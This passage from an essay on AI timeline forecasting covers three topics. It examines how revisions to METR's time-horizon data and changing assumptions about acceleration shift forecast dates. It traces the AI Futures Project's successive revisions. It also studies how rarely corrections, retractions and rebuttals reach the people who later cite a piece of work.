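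In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That was the last model added to the old chart. Several well-known models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still had no figure at that point.

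METR published a new version of its task-length data on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues observe in the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update has much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, AI models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons now double every 3.6 months.

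So the trend has continued beyond the range the old suite could measure. But forecasters shouldn't calculate a growth rate from the old figure of 12 hours to the new one of about 40, because the change in tasks may account for part of the difference, as it apparently did between versions 1.0 and 1.1. The safe comparison uses AI models with results on both suites. The press has already confused the versions. Newsroom America and Faisal both say the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but METR's original long-run estimate was six to seven months.

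### What an error does to a date

If horizons double every *d* months, getting from *h* hours to *H* hours takes *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. Going from 12 hours to 2,000, roughly a working year, requires 7.4 doublings, which would take about 52 months at seven months per doubling and about 30 months at four.

The formula allows us to compare the errors and choices above on one scale. These are the effects on the date at which a trend with a four-month doubling time reaches a given threshold:

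| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| All horizons 20% shorter | 1.3 months later |
| Start from Opus 4.6's private-task horizon instead of its full one | 3 months later |
| All human times wrong by a factor of 2.3 (ErnestScribbler's test of a systematic error) | 4.8 months earlier or later |
| Threshold of three working years instead of one | 6.3 months later |
| Start from 5.3 hours instead of 66 | 14.6 months later |
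| Seven-month doubling instead of four, from 12 to 2,000 hours | 22 months later |

An error that shifts every horizon by the same proportion has little effect on a forecast date several years away. Even the very wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a shift of little more than a year, and a forecaster who fits a trend to many models depends less on that one result. An error in the doubling time matters more, and its effect grows with the distance to the threshold.

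However, the penalty mistake mostly affected new models, so it also changed the slope of the trend. If a forecaster has only two models, released a year apart, with horizons of 1.5 and 12 hours, the horizon doubles three times in twelve months, or once every four months. If the second horizon should have been 20% lower, at 9.6 hours, the doubling time becomes 4.5 months, and the trend reaches 2,000 hours about five months later. Cutting both horizons by 20% would have delayed it by 1.3 months. The effect is smaller with more models, but the mistake inflated the horizons of all the strongest ones, so adding more of them wouldn't have averaged it out.

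All this assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. Many forecasters expect the doublings to speed up, partly because an AI that could do any task would have an infinite horizon. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then goes from 12 to 2,000 hours in about 22 months instead of 30. It becomes infinite after 40 months, because even infinitely many of these shrinking doubling times add up to only 40 months. We can't tell from the results so far whether the doublings will speed up like this, but assuming they will moves the date by more than most of METR's corrections do.

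### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

This assumption was central to a dispute in 2025. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, along with a model of when "superhuman coders" would arrive. titotal, who later analysed the LEAP error, reviewed the model and objected that very little evidence supported it, especially its assumption that horizons would grow faster than exponentially.

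Eli Lifland, replying for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, conceded several points and awarded titotal $500. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not show a typical path to superhuman coders in March 2027, although readers would have assumed it did. They dropped an argument for accelerating growth, about the gap between the models that companies release and the ones they use internally, because it did not work. They also agreed that their forecast of when AI would master RE-Bench was inconsistent with their own time-horizon trend. Finally, they accepted that they had not made clear that their "exponential" case still sped up once AI began to help with research, or that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement after fitting a curve.

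They did not concede the main dispute. Lifland argued that nobody can forecast this subject from data alone, that accelerating growth was plausible (he had put its probability at 45%), and that critics should offer a better model. He at first expected the criticism to have no significant effect on their median, but later added that it might. By then they had posted a revised model without announcing it. Its medians were 2029 and 2030, and it still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

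The misleading graph and the faulty argument were correctable errors, but the rate of acceleration is a choice, and it has remained the weak point. According to the METR note on limitations, a single parameter in the project's later model, for how the difficulty of each doubling changes, can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. The project defines an Automated Coder as an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers.

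The dates for that milestone moved as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

All four main reasons for the April revision involved METR's data. The AI Futures Project switched to version 1.1 of the data, added three newly measured models, and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He didn't say how much each change contributed.

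The change of version could explain much of the faster doubling. Dividing 5.5 months by Costa's ratio of 1.206 gives about 4.6, close to Lifland's new figure. The project also had other reasons for the revision, since the newly measured models had kept up the fast trend, so this doesn't prove that the revision was an artefact of the tasks. But it suggests that forecasters who change versions should recalculate their old forecasts on the new data before announcing that progress has been faster than expected.

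Extrapolating the trend alone gives a date more than a year later than Kokotajlo's April median. An 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, doubling every four months, reaches 2,000 hours in about September 2029. The acceleration built into the model presumably accounts for much of the difference.

By August the team had stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and because people disagree strongly about acceleration. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

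The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers, which Kokotajlo estimated as a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and leads to May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement counts in the forecast's favour, but the uplift numbers are partly guesses by the same people, who had known the earlier dates for months. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070, so the closeness of the medians doesn't mean the forecast is precise.

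The revision of 10 November 2026 moved further from task lengths. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones without AI.

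This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so the November date doesn't belong in the last row of the table. The fair comparison is with Kokotajlo's August forecast for the same milestone, in which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The revision rests on an estimate with a wide range. The speed-up of 1.7 is consistent with raising 2 to the power of 0.8. Treating METR's range in the same way gives a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 2.4, and the lower end would have been much less at odds with the old model. Lifland and colleagues checked their result against several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. Their forecast no longer depends mainly on METR's time horizons, but the largest single influence on it is still an estimate by METR.

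### An audit of the public record

In 2026, Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data by relating the computing power used to train each model to what the model could do. He concluded that the data couldn't support a forecast. Of the 62 systems in his dataset, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. Companies had stopped disclosing compute for the models that METR was most interested in measuring, and none of the closed systems from 2026 had a compute estimate. A line fitted to seven points can't show whether more computing power, better methods or longer testing explains the differences between models.

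Costa also traced the sources of 71 quantitative records and found that 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. He doesn't blame METR for this, since its openness about its methods made the audit possible. But he doesn't count the 52 results as independent confirmations, because they share one set of tasks and one way of fitting curves. A fault in the method, such as the one it had until March, can affect all of them.

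The 73% describes Costa's dataset, not the whole field of AI evaluation. He calls the dataset an audit sample, not a census, and he chose systems partly because they had the records he needed for his original forecast. His finding that none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon is also limited, because he used only version 1.1 results. METR measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its update log.

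The count also seems to include each METR measurement twice. The 26 systems with METR results each have a 50% and an 80% horizon, which makes exactly 52 records. Since both horizons come from the same fitted curve, counting them once would be reasonable and would make METR's share 26 of 45 records, or 58%.

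## Whether corrections reach the people who cite the work

Nobody seems to have measured how often corrections to AI timeline data reach the people who cite the work, so the best evidence comes from other fields, where journals formally retract papers that readers should no longer rely on. In *Characterization of Publications on Post-Retraction Citation of Retracted Articles*, Schneider, Proescholdt and colleagues found 92 studies, up to July 2021, of how people cite papers after a retraction. These studies show what can go wrong, but almost all concern the health sciences, so the rates they report may not apply to AI forecasting.

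### Citations after a retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, started with 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of medical research. They collected 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, in which later articles cited one of these papers. They included only articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, to give authors time to learn of it. Of the passages, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The share of articles that acknowledged it may be somewhat higher, because an article can cite a paper several times and mention the retraction only once.

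Research across all fields has found a similar pattern. In *Propagation of Error*, Cor and Sood (2022) collected over 3,000 retracted articles and checked 256 articles that cited one of them at least a year after its retraction. Only 22 (8.6%) mentioned any problem with the retracted work. Of 87 articles that cited such work earlier, two mentioned a problem.

One of their examples is a 2005 report that human stem cells can spontaneously turn cancerous in the laboratory. Its authors could not repeat the result, which probably came from contaminated cell cultures, and the paper was retracted in 2010. Researchers had cited it over 375 times by then. They have cited it more than 400 times since, mostly without expressing any concern.

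Fame makes a large difference. These are some of the earlier results that Hsiao and Schneider list:

| Retracted work | Later citations that acknowledged the retraction |
|---|---|
| 54 papers on a method of medical imaging | 6 of 559 (1%) |
| 265 papers in the MEDLINE database | 204 of 4,917 (4%) |
| 46 psychology papers | 21 of 131 (16%) |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 95 of 200 (48%) |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, 2011–2018 | 360 of 502 (72%) |

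Newspapers around the world covered the Wakefield case, and even so, more than a quarter of the citations did not mention the retraction.

These rates understate how effective retractions are, because people who hear about a retraction can stop citing the paper. Cor and Sood compared retracted articles with others from the same journals and found that retraction cut citations by nearly half. Suppose 100 articles would have cited a paper if nobody had retracted it. After the retraction, about 50 still cite it, and about four of those mention a problem. If everyone who left the paper out of the other 50 had heard about the retraction, the news reached 54% of the articles. That figure is probably too high, since some of them may have left the paper out for other reasons, but the true share is likely to be well above 9%.

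Some of the silent citations are also harmless, because a plagiarised result can still be true. In a sample of 100 retraction notices, Cor and Sood found that 39 gave plagiarism (including publishing the same work twice) as a main reason.

### Criticism without a retraction

Nobody retracted Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, and most of it didn't warrant retraction. Grace corrected its comparison of experts with non-experts in a blog post, which is much easier to miss than a retraction. PubMed labels retracted papers and links them to the notice, and publishers often add "retracted" to the title. Software can search for these labels. A blog post adds no label to the paper it criticises, so someone who finds the paper through a search engine or another article's references has no reason to look for a correction. A note in the PDF is better placed, but it reaches only people who open that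 copy after the note is added.

Economics offers a closer comparison, because its journals publish criticisms of papers that remain in good standing. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published on its own papers from 2010 to 2020. Most tested whether the original result held up. After a comment appeared, it received about seven citations a year on average, while the original paper received about 74. Even comments that raised serious problems had no visible effect on how often people cited the originals.

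Economists writing in leading journals cited the comments only slightly more often. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found 205 references to the criticised papers in three of these journals, and only 41 (20%) came with a reference to the comment. This rate is still higher than for retractions, although a comment is surely less conspicuous, probably because an economist who knows about a comment may keep citing the original, while a doctor who knows about a retraction usually stops. A low rate of acknowledgement is therefore a worse sign for a disputed paper than for a retracted one.

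An older study of fisheries research by Jeannette Banobi and colleagues found much the same as in economics. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), other researchers had cited seven well-known papers 2,982 times and the 24 rebuttals of those papers 323 times. The evidence from psychology is more encouraging. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) looked at 228 papers whose results other teams had failed to reproduce. They estimated that publishing the failure reduced citations of the original by 14% on average, which is a small drop for a paper whose main result may be false, though the effect grew over time.

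Ankel-Peters and colleagues found that in many of these cases the two sides disagreed about whether the original paper's contribution survived. Armstrong and Sotala, however, accepted Grace's correction to their 2012 paper, so readers who heard of it didn't have to decide whom to believe.

### MIRI's warning and the copies without it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) keeps a list of its papers that have changed substantially since they first went online. According to the list, MIRI added a note to the draft of the 2012 paper on 3 October 2017 to warn readers. This was sixteen and a half months after Grace published the correction on 17 May 2016, and almost five years after the paper came out.

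The entry gives this reason: "The original findings were based on a dataset error." No other entry on the list attributes a change to an error, and MIRI deserves credit for its openness. The sentence is too broad, though. The misread column undermined the comparison between experts and non-experts, but a reader who knows only this sentence could dismiss the whole paper.

The warning also can't reach copies hosted elsewhere. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy's copy still had Armstrong and Sotala's original abstract at the front, which claims that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". There was no warning beside it. The title page has the line "This version contains minor changes", so a reader who sees it could reasonably assume that the copy is up to date.

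Abstracts spread even further than copies, because anyone can paste one into a catalogue. In June 2026, the writer Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography reprinted Armstrong and Sotala's abstract in full, again without a warning. It lists the paper as a chapter in a 2015 book, which would be the finding's third appearance in print, after the 2012 conference volume and the 2014 journal article. People reading the book would not see the note in MIRI's PDF.

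### A sentence by Rodney Brooks

No correction existed for people who cited the finding before May 2016. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cited it in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), an essay telling readers to relax about malevolent AI. He took the lack of difference between experts and non-experts as a sign that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive and that people just guess. He presumably didn't know that both groups included his own predictions.

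Wikipedia's article on artificial general intelligence quotes the 2012 paper as finding "a strong bias towards predicting the arrival of human-level AI" 15 to 25 years ahead. The quoted sentence matches one in Brooks's essay almost word for word, so an editor apparently put Brooks's summary in quotation marks and credited it to Armstrong and Sotala. The summary is fair, but a reader who checks the paper will have trouble finding the quotation.

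The same Wikipedia article describes the paper a second time, without naming its authors, as a "2012 meta-analysis" that found a bias towards 16 to 26 years. It adds that the paper "has been criticized for how it categorized opinions as expert or non-expert", with a reference to Grace's post. The reference leads curious readers to the correction, but "criticized" suggests a difference of opinion, when the paper's authors agreed there had been a mistake. Neither passage mentions the comparison between experts and non-experts, so readers learn that the categories were doubtful but not which result depended on them.

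When a correction is attached to the text, people who copy the text can carry the correction with it. The page with Grace's post shows an automatic notice of a link from another website, which had republished the Wikipedia article along with its reference to the correction. The abstract contained no correction, so copies of it didn't either.

### Four pages that cite the paper

These four web pages cite the 2012 paper and were online after the correction:

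| Page | What it takes from the paper | Mentions the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia on artificial general intelligence | predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead | yes, as a criticism |
| Wikipedia on the Maes-Garreau law | people don't predict AI for the end of their own lives | no |
| Stafforini's bibliography | the whole abstract | no |
| A social media post | the abstract's findings, especially the one about experts | no |

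Two of the four citing sources repeat the mistaken finding, and one mentions the error. The fourth, the Maes-Garreau page, uses a different result from the paper. It is the least worrying of the three that don't mention the error, because that result doesn't depend on the misread column. The page may also be older than the correction, although anyone could have edited it since.

The social media post is the clearest case of a correction not reaching someone who cites the paper. Its author tags it "GenAI", which suggests that it dates from the 2020s, and cautions that the paper is from 2012. The post links to the PDF on MIRI's website, where MIRI says it put the warning. The author then asks what an expert on AI is, if experts' track records are so poor. Grace had asked a similar question about the spreadsheet.

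Four pages are not enough to establish how often people miss the correction. None of them is a research article, two are from the same encyclopedia, and pages that are easy to find may differ from the rest. Measuring this properly would require reading the sentence containing each citation in every work that has cited the paper since May 2016, or in a random sample of those works.

Such a study would probably find many citations that have nothing to do with experts. *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 articles that cited a study of ocean life famous for projecting that all sea fisheries would collapse by 2048. Only 11% referred to the projection, while 40% cited the study on its main subject, biodiversity and what ecosystems provide. If the 2012 paper is similar, counting its citations since 2016 would greatly exaggerate how many people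 still rely on the mistake.

### One date out of two

People who cite the Expert Survey on Progress in AI face a different problem. The survey's 2023 wave produced two headline years, 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor, and both are correct reports of what the calculation gave. To see which of them people use, Adamczewski looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2024 preprint:

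| What the article reports from the survey | Articles |
|---|---|
| The date for tasks (HLMI) only | 6 |
| The date for occupations (FAOL) only | 0 |
| Both dates | 1 |
| Other results, such as the risk of extinction | 2 |
| No numbers | 11 |

The survey gave the two results equal prominence, as Adamczewski points out, but six of the seven articles with a headline date left out the later one. If each of the six had been equally likely to give either date, all six would have given the same one only about one time in 32. The preference for the earlier date is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but we can't tell how strong it is from so few articles, and Google Scholar's first two pages aren't a random sample. Two of the 20 titles look like versions of a single paper, but neither version gives any numbers, so this doesn't affect the seven.

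There was no correction for the six articles to miss. Adamczewski's reanalysis came out at the end of 2024, and in any case it did not show that 2047 was wrong. The articles did quote selectively, perhaps unintentionally. "Every task" sounds like the natural definition of human-level AI, and an author with room for one number will pick the one that seems to answer the question. The omission can still matter a great deal. One of the articles is about AI and real interest rates, and investors who expect full automation in 2047 should behave quite differently from those who expect it in 2116.

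Authors would be more likely to quote both dates if the two always appeared in the same sentence. A warning label would not help here because the number does not need one.

### How the RAND review describes the survey

Careful authors can still misdescribe a source. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues wrote that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, but the questionnaire had told respondents to ignore adoption (see the section on small surveys).

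They also date the survey to its journal publication in 2025, although the researchers answered in 2023. References normally use the publication date, but this is misleading in a field that moves so quickly. A reader who sees "2025" next to 2047 will think that AI researchers recently expected to wait 22 years. The researchers expected to wait about 24 years, and they answered before two years of rapid progress that might have changed their minds. Giving the month of the survey in the text would solve the problem.

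Sarma and colleagues include a footnote warning that such forecasts depend heavily on definitions and on how a question is framed. Many people who quote the survey give no such warning. The footnote should make readers cautious about the exact year, but they would have to open the questionnaire to find out that the review has one of the definitions wrong.

### Corrections to LEAP and METR

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on the expert panel within 18 days of the first complaint, acting much faster than MIRI had. But copies of the announcement with the old wording are still circulating, and they are unusually hard to recognise. The old version gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and the new one a predicted vote share of 23%, so checking an old article's number against the corrected report won't reveal the error.

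METR's correction of March 2026 is easier to trace because it changed the numbers. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12, so readers can tell which version a source is using. Metavert's guide gives both figures and explains the difference, which is more useful than replacing the old figure without comment.

An article from February 2026 that gives the higher figure was right when it came out, and few publications update old news. The outdated figure spreads when someone finds that article months later and repeats the figure in a new one. METR's figures therefore need a date and version number wherever they appear, since "METR found 14.5 hours" was accurate for only a few weeks.

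This correction moves a forecast by only months, so missing it does little harm. Quoting 2047 without 2116 hides a much larger gap of 69 years, although neither date contains an error.

### What helps a correction travel

The simplest measure is to put the correction at the address where people already find the work, as MIRI and the Forecasting Research Institute did. The correction then reaches every later visitor, including those who have never heard of the dispute. This works best if other websites link to the original instead of hosting their own copies. Where copies exist, the authors can write to the hosts, which might take a few emails for a paper like Armstrong and Sotala's.

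The notice should have a date and state exactly which results have changed. Readers need the date to tell whether an article that cites the work appeared before or after the correction. If the notice doesn't specify the changed results, they may ignore a valid result or keep using an incorrect one. For the 2012 paper, one sentence on the first page would be enough, saying that the comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a misread column and that the other results don't use that column.

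Version logs help people who want to know why two sources disagree. METR publishes a log of updates, and AI Impacts' wiki shows when each page last changed. MIRI's list gives the date of every revision and, for some papers, points readers to arXiv, which keeps the old versions. But a log on a separate page is useful mainly to someone who already suspects a change. MIRI also describes its list as incomplete, so a paper that isn't on it may still have been revised.

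Journals have more powerful tools. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the PubMed study, wants every retraction notice to be public and every article to carry standard data about its status, according to the Illinois News Bureau. Her case study suggests that people may cite retracted papers less when the retraction is easier to see. Cor and Sood propose that publishers automatically check new manuscripts against databases of retracted work, and that browser add-ons flag retracted papers in search results. They also suggest tools to propose corrections to the reference collections people post on open platforms such as GitHub. Collections that researchers keep on their own computers would remain a problem. Cor and Sood think these collections are one reason people keep citing retracted work, and they mention an earlier study that found 1,340 retracted articles in personal Mendeley libraries.

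These tools look for retractions, so they would have missed the error in the 2012 paper. They would also miss a corrected sentence in an institute's report or a new fit to METR's data. Most writing about AI timelines appears outside journals, so authors who cite it have to check for corrections themselves. They can open the original page on the day they cite it, read any notice there and record the version they used. Authors who did this would have found MIRI's warning, the change to the LEAP report and the new METR figures.
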